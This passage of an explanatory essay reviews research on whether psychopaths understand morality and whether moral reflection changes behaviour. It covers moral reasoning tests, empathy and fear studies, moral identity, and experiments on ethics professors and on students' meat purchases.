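Other tests measure the reasons people give. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that moral reasoning develops through three levels, each with two stages. At the preconventional level, people think about punishment and their own interests. At the conventional level, they look to other people's intentions and to authority. At the postconventional level, which most people never reach, they appeal to general principles such as human rights.

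In Kohlberg's most famous dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. The score depends on the reasons people give, so either answer can get a high score. One person may say he should steal it because a life matters more than a law, and another that he shouldn't because theft undermines laws that everyone depends on. Someone who says he shouldn't because he might go to prison gets a low score. Kohlberg's interviewers asked people for their reasons. In a later questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, people rank reasons that the researchers supply.

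Psychopaths do not consistently reason about morality at a lower level than other people. Link, Scherer and Byrne (1977) used Kohlberg's interview and found that psychopaths scored significantly higher than non-psychopaths. But Campbell and colleagues (2009) used the questionnaire and found that more psychopathic people reasoned at a lower level, giving more weight to self-interest and less to principles such as human rights. Two other studies found no significant relation, although one had only ten participants.

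Marshall and colleagues found a pooled correlation of .10 between psychopathy and less advanced reasoning. This estimate did not include Link's study and was not reliably different from zero (p = .11). However, psychopathic people put less weight on principled reasons in the five samples that reported the standard score from the Defining Issues Test (r = −.22). Publication bias may have exaggerated the small overall correlation. Across both reasoning tests and dilemmas, the average correlation was .18 in published samples and .03 in unpublished ones, though this difference was just short of statistical significance.

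Low verbal ability could also explain poor scores, because the reasons in these tests are abstract and wordy. *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 191 American students. Those who described themselves as more selfish, uncaring and manipulative favoured principled reasons less (r = −.29), and the correlation was almost the same after controlling for vocabulary (−.26). But coldheartedness, measured on a different questionnaire, had no reliable relation with moral reasoning (−.08), so the result seems to depend on which questions are used to measure callousness.

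A low score also may not show a lack of knowledge. Someone may understand human rights well enough and still honestly rank self-interest first because that is what he cares about, and the test cannot distinguish him from someone who doesn't understand them. Someone else may rank human rights first because it sounds impressive.

### What people count as morally relevant

In a third kind of questionnaire, people report their concerns directly. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, they rate how relevant harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. Marshall and colleagues analysed these results separately, with nine samples and 4,294 participants, because the questionnaire has no correct answers. They compare the five concerns to taste buds, since preferring sweet food to salty food is not a mistake.

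| Moral concern | Correlation with psychopathy | Reliably different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | −.26 | Yes |
| Fairness | −.17 | Yes |
| Purity | −.15 | Yes |
| Authority | −.14 | Yes |
| Loyalty | −.07 | No |

Psychopathic people said that harm mattered less to them, which is close to a definition of callousness. They also gave less weight to most of the other concerns, and the correlation for harm was not significantly stronger than the others. So they may have somewhat less interest in morality in general, rather than a specific indifference to suffering. Either way, the questionnaire measures values more than knowledge, and psychopathy correlates more strongly with its harm scores than it does, on average, with responses to dilemmas (.16) or moral reasoning (.10).

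### Accidents and threats

The best evidence that psychopaths judge some acts differently comes from less familiar cases, such as accidental harm. Young and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed a difference because they focused on deliberate harm. Someone who feels nothing for the victim can still condemn a poisoner by noticing that the poisoner meant to kill. If the death was an accident, there is no bad intention to condemn, so any discomfort about the act has to come from what happened to the victim.

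Researchers tested 20 psychopaths and 25 non-psychopaths in a Wisconsin prison. The two groups had nearly the same average IQ. In one story, Grace puts white powder in her friend's coffee. The story has four versions, which vary whether the powder is sugar or poison and which of the two she believes it is. The prisoners rated each act from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable).

| Type of act | Psychopaths | Non-psychopaths |
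|---|---|---|
| Intentional harm | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Attempted harm | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accidental harm | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| No harm, none intended | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The two groups gave almost the same ratings except for accidents, which the psychopaths found more acceptable. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, but it only just reached significance (p = .05). Young and colleagues think this is because psychopaths are less affected by the victim's suffering, although they also consider that psychopaths may focus on the stated intention and pay less attention to the outcome. The trait scores give the emotional explanation little support. The affective facet, which is closest to callousness, was almost uncorrelated with ratings of accidents (r = .08). The interpersonal facet was somewhat more correlated with them (r = .24), but neither correlation was significant in a sample of this size.

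The psychopaths' answer is also hard to call a mistake. Grace could not have known that the powder was poison, so forgiving her is arguably the more reasonable response, as Young and colleagues acknowledge. If the answer does reflect a deficit, teaching psychopaths moral principles would not obviously correct it.

Threats are a clearer case, because principles don't tell us to forgive frightening people on purpose. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) argue that most research has looked at physical injury, although psychopaths' real difficulty is with other people's fear. In the first of three studies, 40 students and local residents judged how acceptable it was to say things such as "You better watch your back". More psychopathic participants found frightening statements more acceptable (r = .35). Psychopathy was not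 reliably related to how much participants said harm mattered on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (r = −.13).

In the other two studies, with 39 and 51 people, the researchers separated fear from injury. In one scenario, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock at him. The rock either knocks him out or just misses, and he may or may not see it coming. People with low psychopathy scores judged it worse to frighten the stranger than to miss him without his noticing. People with high scores did not, even though they agreed it was wrong to injure him.

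Participants who were more psychopathic did not generally think the victims were less frightened. They apparently knew that the man in the park was afraid but did not think his fear made the act worse. If so, explaining how he felt would not change their verdict. Cardinale and Marsh point out, though, that they had made the fear in the stories obvious, so they could not test whether these participants have trouble noticing fear in real life.

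These findings need replication with larger samples and with psychopaths. In the two rock-throwing studies, "high" scorers were the more psychopathic half of a small group of mostly female students and local residents. Psychopathy had no significant linear relation to ratings of the fear-only stories after adjusting for high scorers' general tendency to find everything more acceptable. The difference between the two halves of the group was significant in the second study (p = .027) but not quite in the third (p = .052). However, people in the third study who found it more acceptable to frighten others reported more unprovoked, goal-directed aggression (r = .44), so the judgments may be related to conduct.

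### Reciting and understanding

The main objection to saying that psychopaths know right from wrong is that they may have learned the answers without understanding them. Marshall and colleagues quote a remark from 1962 that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music". An adult who has been through school, courts and prison has had many chances to learn what people say about theft and violence, and good reasons to repeat it.

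Brain imaging gives this objection some support. Cardinale and Marsh cite several studies in which more psychopathic people seemed to rely less on the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and more on frontal areas involved in deliberate reasoning, even when they reached ordinary verdicts. Larsen's doubts about brain research on psychopathy apply here too. Even if psychopaths reach their answers in an unusual way, they may still understand them. Many colour-blind drivers identify a red traffic light by its position, and they know what it means and why they should stop.

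A change in circumstances could expose someone who is only reciting moral rules, just as rearranging the traffic lights would get a colour-blind driver into trouble. Suppose a woman promises her neighbour that she will not enter his flat while he is away, and then smells gas coming from under his door. Someone who has only memorised "keep your promises" will say that she should stay out, while someone who understands what promises are for will say that she should go in. The moral/conventional test is similar, because people have to judge whether breaking a rule would still be wrong if the authority behind it gave permission. Psychopathic prisoners' performance on the forced-choice version is therefore better evidence of understanding than their agreement that stealing is wrong.

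A stronger test would use many new cases of this sort and ask people to explain their answers in their own words, since choosing from a list only requires them to recognise a good reason. Participants would need to answer anonymously, so that prisoners could not improve their chances of parole by sounding remorseful. Cima and colleagues also wonder whether psychopaths' judgments would look less normal under time pressure, although slow answers can show understanding too.

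A prisoner who passed such a test by explaining why the woman should break her promise would have the relevant moral knowledge in the ordinary sense, and a course on why it is wrong to hurt people would teach him little. Some people would say that he still did not understand, because he was not moved. They use "understand" in a more demanding sense that includes caring, so no set of correct answers could show that a callous person understands morality. Philosophers dispute whether that sense is the right one.

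## If they understand, why are they not moved?

A mugger may know that his victim is terrified and that terrifying people is wrong, yet carry on. Psychologists disagree about what he is missing. He may understand other people less well than he seems to, or his body may barely react to their fear. He may be focused on the money, or he may not care about being a decent person. Greater insight would help much more in some of these cases than in others.

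### Do psychopaths misread other people?

If psychopaths hurt people partly because they misjudge what others think and feel, they might behave better once they understood. The ability to judge this correctly, cognitive empathy, is much the same as what psychologists call "theory of mind". In one common test, people have to spot when a character in a story has said something tactless.

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 people who had taken tests like this. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse (r = −.13). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 46 in 100 people with above-average psychopathy would score above average on the tests, compared with about 54 in 100 people with below-average psychopathy.

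| Condition | Strength of the link with poorer theory of mind (r) |
|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | .13 |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | .21 |
| Major depression | .28 |
| Bipolar disorder | .30 |
| First episode of psychosis | .45 |
| Schizophrenia | .48 to .53 |

People with depression have more trouble with these tests than psychopathic people do, but they are not generally callous. So difficulty reading others can't be enough to make someone callous.

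We can't even be sure that the most psychopathic people have this difficulty. Among people in prisons, forensic units and psychiatric hospitals, the correlation was −.11, with a confidence interval that included zero. Most single studies are too small to settle the matter. Song and colleagues estimate that the typical study had only about a 22% chance of detecting an effect of average size, so a report that psychopaths did as well as everyone else is weak evidence that they have no deficit.

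The results don't support the idea that psychopaths are gifted mind-readers either. The correlations were about the same for inferring thoughts and intentions (−.15) as for inferring feelings (−.12). Many researchers had expected psychopaths to be poor at inferring feelings but good at inferring thoughts and intentions, which a manipulator needs to know. Song and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may often manipulate others with guesswork and shallow flattery instead.

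Better understanding of other people could fill this gap, but the gap is small, and filling it would mainly help people who already care a little.

### A weak emotional response

James Blair, whose work on moral rules and conventions came up in the previous section, thinks psychopaths have more trouble feeling what others feel than working it out. In his theory, a small child who hits another child is upset by the crying that follows, and after this has happened a few times, the thought of hitting someone becomes unpleasant in itself. A child who hardly reacts to crying will not learn to avoid hitting in this way. He can still learn that hitting makes people cry, but knowing this does not make the thought of hitting unpleasant to him.

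Some of the evidence comes from pupils, which widen when people are emotionally aroused. Gillespie and his colleagues showed pictures of faces to prisoners with a history of violence, and the pupils of the more psychopathic prisoners changed little in response to frightened faces (*Can psychopaths change?*, 2026). Burley, Gray and Snowden tested 82 male offenders with mental disorders (*Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy*, 2018). Those who scored high on Factor 1, which covers the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, had weaker pupil responses to unpleasant images and angry faces. Their responses to pleasant images were not weaker, so generally sluggish pupils don't explain the result.

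Experiments on fear show more directly that people can know something without reacting to it. In a conditioning experiment, participants repeatedly see one face just before something unpleasant happens to them, and a different face when nothing happens. Most people soon start to sweat slightly when they see the first face. *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* found that the most psychopathic criminals reacted weakly or not at all, and that the affective facet accounted for most of this. Yet participants with the weakest bodily reactions still rated the first face as more negative than the second. They may have known what it meant without being afraid, although the paper also considers the possibility that their ratings were mimicry. The unpleasant event happened to the participants themselves, so the gap between knowing and reacting may not be specific to other people's suffering.

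Other evidence is less favourable to the theory. According to *A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy*, no single method has consistently found an emotional deficit. After controlling for intelligence, one study of more than 300 male offenders found that psychopathy made no difference to how they processed facial expressions.

If Blair is right, facts alone can't replace the missing reaction. An adult who lacks it could memorise what frightens and hurts people, but he would still need a reason to avoid doing it. For most people, discomfort at someone else's distress is one such reason. In the simple model from the first section, an adult without that discomfort would estimate the harm accurately but give it a weight close to zero.

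### Empathy on request

Blair's theory would be less discouraging if psychopaths could feel empathy but usually didn't. Harma Meffert and colleagues tested this in Groningen by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and a control group. *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (Medical Xpress, 2013) describes the experiment.

Participants first watched short clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers told them to watch as they would a favourite film. Participants saw the same clips again and tried to feel what the people in them were feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, including slapping them, to find which brain regions were active when participants felt the touch themselves.

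When the psychopathic offenders were just watching, they had less activity in these regions than the control group. When they tried to empathise, the difference almost entirely disappeared, according to the researchers' press statement. The title of their paper makes the weaker claim that the deliberate responses were "relatively normal".

Shane and Groat obtained similar results with a different task. In *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, they asked offenders to look at unpleasant pictures and either respond naturally or try to strengthen or weaken their emotional response. Psychopathic offenders could produce a wide range of emotional responses when they tried. Shane and Groat conclude that there is an important difference between "cannot" and "do not", although they stress that psychopaths do not feel normal levels of emotion in daily life.

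A larger study points the other way. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, including 37 who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. When the men imagined someone else in pain, those with higher Factor 1 scores had weaker responses in the amygdala and in the insula, which is involved in the unpleasantness of pain. Among the most psychopathic men, higher Factor 1 scores also went with more activity in the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. Some of them may have enjoyed the thought, but the scans don't establish this because the region has other functions too. If they did enjoy it, getting them to imagine pain more vividly would make matters worse, as it did for the sadistic factory owner.

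Decety and colleagues had about twice as many highly psychopathic participants as Meffert's study, which is a reason to give their result more weight. However, the two studies gave different instructions, and imagining a stranger's pain is a different task from watching a film of it. Meffert's participants also weren't told to empathise until their second viewing, so the change could partly reflect having seen the clips before.

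Even if Meffert's result is right, it doesn't show that the offenders cared about anyone. A brain region that is active both when a man is slapped and when he watches someone else being slapped may help him represent the other person's pain, but a torturer needs to represent pain too. The researchers did not test whether the men would give up anything to spare someone else a slap. The review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls even the more modest conclusion, that psychopaths can work out what others feel but don't do so unprompted, "somewhat speculative" because the findings are purely neural.

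Some behavioural evidence does support the conclusion. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks where they are told to take someone else's perspective, but considerably worse on tasks where doing so is left up to them. Most such studies are small, so they may have missed a modest deficit on the tasks with instructions.

Keysers and Gazzola, in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, distinguish the ability to empathise from the tendency to do so. They suggest that the tendency may better predict whether people make sacrifices to help others. This seems plausible, since people who could help are rarely told to imagine how the person in need feels.

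Self-understanding could help in some cases. Suppose a man loves his daughter but keeps saying cruel things to her, because her feelings don't register unless he makes an effort. If he learned this about himself, he could decide to make the effort. A man who loved nobody could learn the same thing and have no reason to act on it. The researchers gave participants in the scanner a reason to empathise by asking them to. Gillespie suggests that psychopaths may lack the motivation for empathy rather than the capacity. If so, the question is whether understanding can produce that motivation.

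### Narrow attention

The psychologist Joseph Newman has a different explanation, called response modulation theory. He argues that psychopaths have trouble shifting their attention once they are pursuing a goal, so they fail to process information unrelated to it. A thief reaching for a handbag may hardly notice the owner's frightened face, though he could react to it fairly normally if he were focusing on it. In this view, psychopaths' emotional deficit appears only in particular situations.

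Shane and Groat say their results are broadly consistent with the theory, since psychopathic offenders had stronger emotional responses when responding emotionally was their main task. But they don't endorse the theory, and other findings are harder to reconcile with it. Decety and colleagues also made focusing on another person's pain the main task, and the most callous prisoners still responded weakly. In Meffert's experiment, the offenders responded weakly when they were only watching a film, with no obvious goal to distract them.

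It is also difficult to tell narrow attention from weak emotion. *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment* found that fear in a face did not speed up attention in people with elevated psychopathic traits. Perhaps these people don't react to fear because they don't attend to it. But emotional things normally attract attention, so perhaps they don't attend to fear because it doesn't affect them.

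The theory has the most trouble explaining planned cruelty. A blackmailer spends weeks thinking about what his victim fears. Because that fear is central to his plan, he should process it fully, yet it doesn't stop him. This case matters because, according to research cited by Camara, Sergiou and colleagues in *On the possibility to modulate psychopathic traits via non-invasive brain stimulation*, the callous and manipulative traits of Factor 1 are the ones that predict planned, predatory violence.

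If narrow attention is the problem, the person already knows how victims feel, so a lecture on it would add little. He needs that knowledge to come to mind while he is reaching for the handbag. Practice at noticing other people's reactions might achieve that, and a later section covers training of this kind that researchers have tried. It would bring out whatever concern he already has, but wouldn't create any.

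### Moral identity

Some people who feel little for a stranger still treat him decently, because they think of themselves as honest or kind and want to live up to that. Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's idea of who they are. Glenn and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people lack this motivation.

In their first study, 204 visitors to a psychology website read a list of traits such as caring and fair, and rated how much they agreed with statements such as that having these traits was an important part of who they were. More psychopathic people had a much weaker moral identity. People who scored one standard deviation higher on psychopathy scored on average 0.55 standard deviations lower on moral identity, after adjusting for age, sex and education (β = −.55). The callous, manipulative traits were more strongly associated with a weak moral identity (β =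 −.45) than the impulsive, antisocial ones (β = −.19).

A second questionnaire, which 221 people completed, also covered traits with no moral content, such as being funny, logical or energetic. More psychopathic people identified less with the moral traits (−.43) but just as much with the non-moral ones (−.003). So they seem to have a normal interest in what they are like, apart from whether they are good. The result for non-moral traits is less certain, because answers about them were not very consistent with one another (α = .42), and an unreliable scale makes real differences harder to detect.

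Glenn and colleagues then tested whether differences in moral judgment explained the relation between psychopathy and moral identity. They gave 214 new participants sacrificial dilemmas, including one in which a parent must smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing a group of villagers. The relation was −.57 before they controlled for these judgments and −.54 after, so people's views on sacrificing one person to save several explain almost none of it. But dilemmas like these have no agreed right answer, so the result doesn't rule out that a poorer grasp of morality explains some of the relation.

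The evidence that weak moral identity causes bad behaviour is thin. Participants chose to take the surveys and described themselves. Few of them can have been clinical psychopaths, and nobody observed their behaviour. Weak moral identity may also be another description of callousness rather than an explanation of it, because asking people whether being caring is important to them is not very different from asking whether they are callous.

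If the explanation is right, self-understanding would mainly help people who already want to be good. A manager who thinks of herself as fair may be horrified to learn that she has been bullying her staff, and this may lead her to change. Someone who has no wish to be fair could learn the same thing about himself and feel no conflict. Better moral reasoning might not give him that wish either. Glenn and colleagues note that people regarded as moral exemplars tend to have a strong moral identity, but don't necessarily reason better about morality.

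### Changing the brain directly

Different psychopaths may lack different things. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* argues that emotional problems in psychopathy may arise through several processes rather than one underlying deficit. But if psychopaths usually lack a response rather than knowledge, it might be possible to strengthen the response without teaching them anything.

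Brain stimulation is an attempt to do this. Researchers apply magnetic pulses or a weak electric current to the scalp, which can make the brain tissue underneath more or less excitable. In a 2026 meta-analysis, Camara and colleagues combined studies that measured affective empathy, guilt and helpful behaviour such as giving money away. Stimulation meant to make tissue more excitable increased these on average (g = 0.39 for magnetic and 0.33 for electrical, with one outlying study excluded from each group). A type of electrical stimulation meant to make tissue less excitable reduced them (g = −0.43).

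People don't learn anything about others from a current through the scalp, so if the effects are real, insight can't explain them. But the average effects are a poor guide to what any one study will find. For magnetic stimulation, Camara and colleagues expect the true effect in a new study to fall anywhere between −1.2 and 2.0, from a large reduction to a very large increase. There were also signs that studies of electrical stimulation with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Most experiments involved only one session and hardly any followed people up, so we mostly don't know whether participants who gave away more money were still more generous a week later.

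More than 90% of the studies tested healthy adults, who presumably already had some concern for others. Camara and colleagues found only one study of psychopathic people, and it had null results. This appears to be a trial in which 50 male forensic patients with addictions had ten 20-minute sessions of real or sham electrical stimulation. The stimulation made no significant difference to their emotional reactions, empathy or psychopathy scores. One null result doesn't prove that the method can't work, especially since it is unclear how many of the men were highly psychopathic.

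Another trial began in June 2026, according to a listing on Syfrah. The researchers plan to recruit 60 adults with elevated psychopathic traits and compare real with sham magnetic stimulation over three sessions. They will mainly measure changes in social cognition, cognitive processing and brain connectivity, all of which could improve without the participants caring more about anyone.

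## Does moral reflection change how ordinary people behave?

Most people care about others to some degree but often fail to do what they think they should. If thinking hard about morality barely changes their behavior, we should expect it to have even less effect on people who don't care about others.

Psychologists use the term "judgment-action gap" for the difference between what people judge to be right and what they do. Augusto Blasi drew attention to it in a 1980 review of research on moral reasoning, which found that people who reasoned at a higher level tended to behave somewhat better, but that the relation was too weak for reasoning alone to explain behavior. Blasi later argued that moral identity, which tends to be weaker in psychopathic people, helps to close the gap.

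### Four accounts of what reflection does

Professional ethicists are useful to study because they think about morality for a living. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) sets out four simple accounts of how that thinking might affect their behavior.

Suppose a philosopher who eats bacon spends a month reading about factory farms. On the first account, she discovers that eating bacon is wrong and gives it up. On the second, she goes on eating it and finds an argument that makes it seem acceptable. On the third, she discovers that it is wrong and eats it anyway. On the fourth, she changes neither her opinion nor her diet.

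The second account also has a version in which the argument makes her behave worse. For example, someone tempted to steal a library book might leave it alone until he thinks of a clever reason why taking it would be fine.

The accounts make different predictions about how ethicists should compare with other professors.

| What reflection does | Ethicists' conduct | Match between their views and their conduct |
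|---|---|---|
| Finds moral truths and improves conduct | Better | Closer |
| Rationalises existing conduct | The same, or worse in the darker version | Closer |
| Finds moral truths without affecting conduct | The same | Perhaps looser |
| Does neither | The same | The same |

These predictions assume that ethicists reflect more than other professors about choices in their own lives, and that they did not start out morally worse.

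### How ethics professors behave

In early 2009, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five American states. They got replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The professors rated how good or bad it is to do things like eat meat or ignore students' emails, and then reported what they did themselves.

People tend to flatter themselves in surveys, so the researchers checked some of the answers. They looked up voting records, compared the philosophers' answers with the membership list of the American Philosophical Association, and sent professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students. They also offered half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey, to see which groups would respond to the offer.

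| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say giving 10% of income to charity is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income given in 2008, among donors | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Votes per year in state records | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
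| Replies to three student emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Overall score for good conduct, out of 7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Ethicists had stricter views about meat and charity, but overall they behaved about the same as everyone else. Their response rate was 59% with or without the offer of a donation. The offer did seem to motivate the other philosophers, whose response rate was 67% with it and 59% without.

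The figures on meat are less clear than the table suggests. When asked about a typical week, 27% of ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 13% of other professors. But these answers seem to understate how much meat the professors ate. Of those who said they ate meat at only one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before, when the expected share was at most about 14%.

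The direct checks also suggest caution about self-reports. Among 122 professors who said they answered every student email and received all three test messages, only 31% replied to all three. Ethicists were no more honest than other philosophers about whether they belonged to the American Philosophical Association. Among philosophers not on its membership list, 44% of ethicists and 39% of non-ethicists said they were members.

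These results make the first account hard to defend, at least as a claim about the average ethicist. The fourth doesn't easily explain why ethicists have stricter views, unless people with strict views are more likely to go into ethics. Rationalisation should have made ethicists' views match their conduct more closely than in the other groups, but across all the measures the match was about equally weak in all three. Voting was an exception. All three groups voted equally often, but ethicists who thought more highly of voting also voted more (r = .36), while there was no such relation among professors outside philosophy (r = .01). That is what we'd expect if ethicists adjust their opinions to suit their habits. The third account fits the figures on meat and charity fairly well, provided that the stricter views are correct. Schwitzgebel and Rust think the truth is probably a mixture of these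 accounts.

Ethicists mostly behaved no better than other philosophers in the studies that Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) describe in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*. At conferences that had no way to enforce payment, 74% of ethicists paid their fees, compared with 76% of other philosophers. Among fairly obscure philosophy books that were off the library shelf, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the others. But audiences at sessions on environmental ethics left less rubbish behind than other audiences (3.0% against 11.9% per person). Perhaps reflection improves conduct only on the narrow topics that someone studies closely, although tidy people may also be more likely to take up environmental ethics.

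Other researchers repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On almost every issue, ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues. Vegetarianism was the exception, because ethicists disapproved of eating meat more strongly and reported eating less of it. This may be another case where close study of a narrow topic affects conduct, but the evidence is self-reported. Meat-eating also differed much more between the American and European samples than between ethicists and their colleagues, so culture probably matters more than reflection.

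Ethicists seem to behave no better than anyone else, possibly because reflection improves their conduct about as often as it gives them an excuse to behave badly. Another possibility is that they changed when they first studied ethics as undergraduates and have changed little since.

Rust and Schwitzgebel suggest a third explanation that would be more encouraging for anyone hoping to improve callous people. Some people may be drawn to ethics because their moral feelings are weak, so they have to reason their way to what others find obvious. If so, reflection may have raised them from below average to average. The researchers say they don't mean psychopaths, and nobody has shown that ethicists start out this way. Even if they do, ethicists presumably want to know what is right, which a thoroughly callous person may not.

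### Teaching students about meat

An experiment is better evidence than a comparison of professors. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) report what they believe was the first controlled study of ordinary philosophy teaching to measure conduct outside the classroom. Cokelet and Singer expected the teaching to work, but Schwitzgebel's research on ethicists led him to expect no detectable effect.

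The researchers assigned 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, to classes on one of two topics. Some read an article arguing that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering on factory farms, and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film at home that included footage from such farms. The other students had a similar class on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus. The students did not know anyone was tracking their purchases, as Schwitzgebel confirms under his blog post *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021).

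The same researchers describe a follow-up in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). This time all 730 students in the study had the class on meat, and about half began it by watching the film. The comparison group was 226 students who were not taking any of the courses.

| Group | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| First study: class on meat | 28% | 25% |
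| First study: class on charity | 28% | 29% |
| Follow-up: class on meat, with film | 30% | 21% |
| Follow-up: class on meat, without film | 30% | 25% |
| Follow-up: no class | 31% | 30% |

Across the film and non-film classes combined, the share of purchases with meat fell from 30% to 23% in the follow-up. The effect was modest in both studies, and hardly anyone became a vegetarian. In the first study, only one student had clearly bought meat before the class and then appeared to stop altogether. Most of the change came from many students buying meat a little less often.

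In the first study, the effect lasted at least several weeks with no sign of fading, but the receipts covered too short a period to show whether it was permanent. The pandemic kept the researchers from looking for longer effects in the follow-up. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a similar experiment at Occidental College, where economics students had a class on how eating meat affects the climate and their health. In the 2020 version of that study, the share of purchases with meat fell from about 58% to 54% and then drifted back over the academic year, but a version published in 2023 reported a reduction that lasted three years.

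The film may have helped, but it is hard to say how much. In the follow-up, meat purchases fell by about nine percentage points among students who saw it and five among those who did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions. It also did not make them more willing to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Of the students who saw the film, 36% made the pledge, compared with 41% of the others.

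However, the evidence that reading and discussion alone are enough is weak. Only 113 of the students in the follow-up had usable receipts, and the fall without the film was barely significant (p = .047). Among purchases of at least $4.99, which are more likely to be full meals, the fall without the film (from 50% to 47%) was not reliable.

The first study had weaknesses too. The researchers could not assign all the students at random, and everyone who taught the classes on meat was a vegetarian, so students may have been copying their teachers. The follow-up makes copying less likely, because students with non-vegetarian teachers also bought less meat afterwards (from 28% to 23%). Students in the first study also received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only 10% of those who used it chose a vegetarian meal, whichever class they had taken. But two-thirds of the vouchers went unused,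 so this is weak evidence against an effect.

It is also unclear whether the students bought less meat because they had come to think eating it was wrong. After the first study, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. But stronger agreement was only weakly correlated with buying less meat (r = −.13), and a stated intention to avoid factory-farmed meat was not a much better predictor (r = −.22).

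The charity classes may even have backfired. Students who had read that it was wrong to buy luxuries instead of saving lives were less likely than the other group to say they would avoid expensive luxuries (d = −0.25). The researchers suggest that these students may have resented the challenge or seen more clearly how much they would have to give up.

### Do moral reasoning and moral identity predict conduct?

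*Moral development and recidivism* (2011), a meta-analysis by Van Vugt and colleagues, combined 19 studies of 15,992 offenders. Those with more mature moral reasoning and related abilities reoffended less (r = .20). The relation was weaker for moral emotions (r = .11).

The strength of the relation depends heavily on how researchers measure moral development and reoffending. For moral development as a whole, the correlation was .32 when offenders reported their own reoffending and .09 when researchers used official records. Official records miss many crimes, which could make a real relation look weaker. But an offender who wants to make a good impression may give principled answers and hide new crimes, which would make the relation look stronger than it is. If the correlation from official records is accurate, moral development and reoffending share less than 1% of their variation.

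A correlation also doesn't show that improving someone's moral reasoning would prevent crime. *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments and similar studies on programmes that try to improve young offenders' moral reasoning, for instance by having them discuss moral dilemmas. The programmes improved moral judgment (d = 0.39), so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant did better than about 65% of the control group. But they had almost no effect on reoffending (d = 0.03).

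This looks like an experimental example of Blasi's gap between moral judgment and action. But although eleven of the studies measured moral judgment and eleven measured reoffending, only two measured both. So the improvements in judgment and the data on reoffending come mostly from different groups of young people.

If Blasi was right about identity, moral identity should predict conduct better than moral reasoning does. Hertz and Krettenauer's *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (2016) combined 111 studies and found that people with a stronger moral identity behaved somewhat better (r = .22). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 57 in 100 people with above-average moral identity behave better than average, compared with 43 in 100 of those below average. The relation was about as strong for helping others as for avoiding harmful conduct.

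That relation is modest, and Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures do. The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports and lowest in studies that measured moral identity indirectly or used prompts to bring it to mind. Experiments with prompts would be better evidence that moral identity causes good conduct, so their weak results are a reason for caution.

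Moral identity may also predict conduct partly because people with a strong moral identity feel moral emotions more strongly. *Linking moral identity with moral emotions* (Lefebvre and Krettenauer, 2019) found that the two tended to go together, especially when researchers measured the emotions as lasting traits (r = .38). Someone who returns a lost wallet because she thinks of herself as honest might also feel guilty if she kept it.

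### Why the meat classes may have worked

The most plausible explanation for these results is that reflection can change people's behavior when it engages a concern they already have. Before the follow-up class, 37% of the students already agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, and many of the others probably disliked the idea of animals suffering. In the simple model from the first section, these students gave animals' welfare some weight, and the class may have raised their estimate of the harm or made them more likely to think of it at lunch. Choosing a cheese sandwich instead of a burger is a small sacrifice, so even a small weight could be enough. The sacrifices proposed in the charity classes were much larger, which may be why those classes had less success.

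None of these studies tests this explanation directly. The researchers did not measure how much students cared about animals before the class and then check whether those who cared more changed more. Schwitzgebel and colleagues list other ways the classes might have worked. Vegetarianism may have come to seem more normal, or students may have found ham less appealing without changing their minds about whether eating it was wrong.

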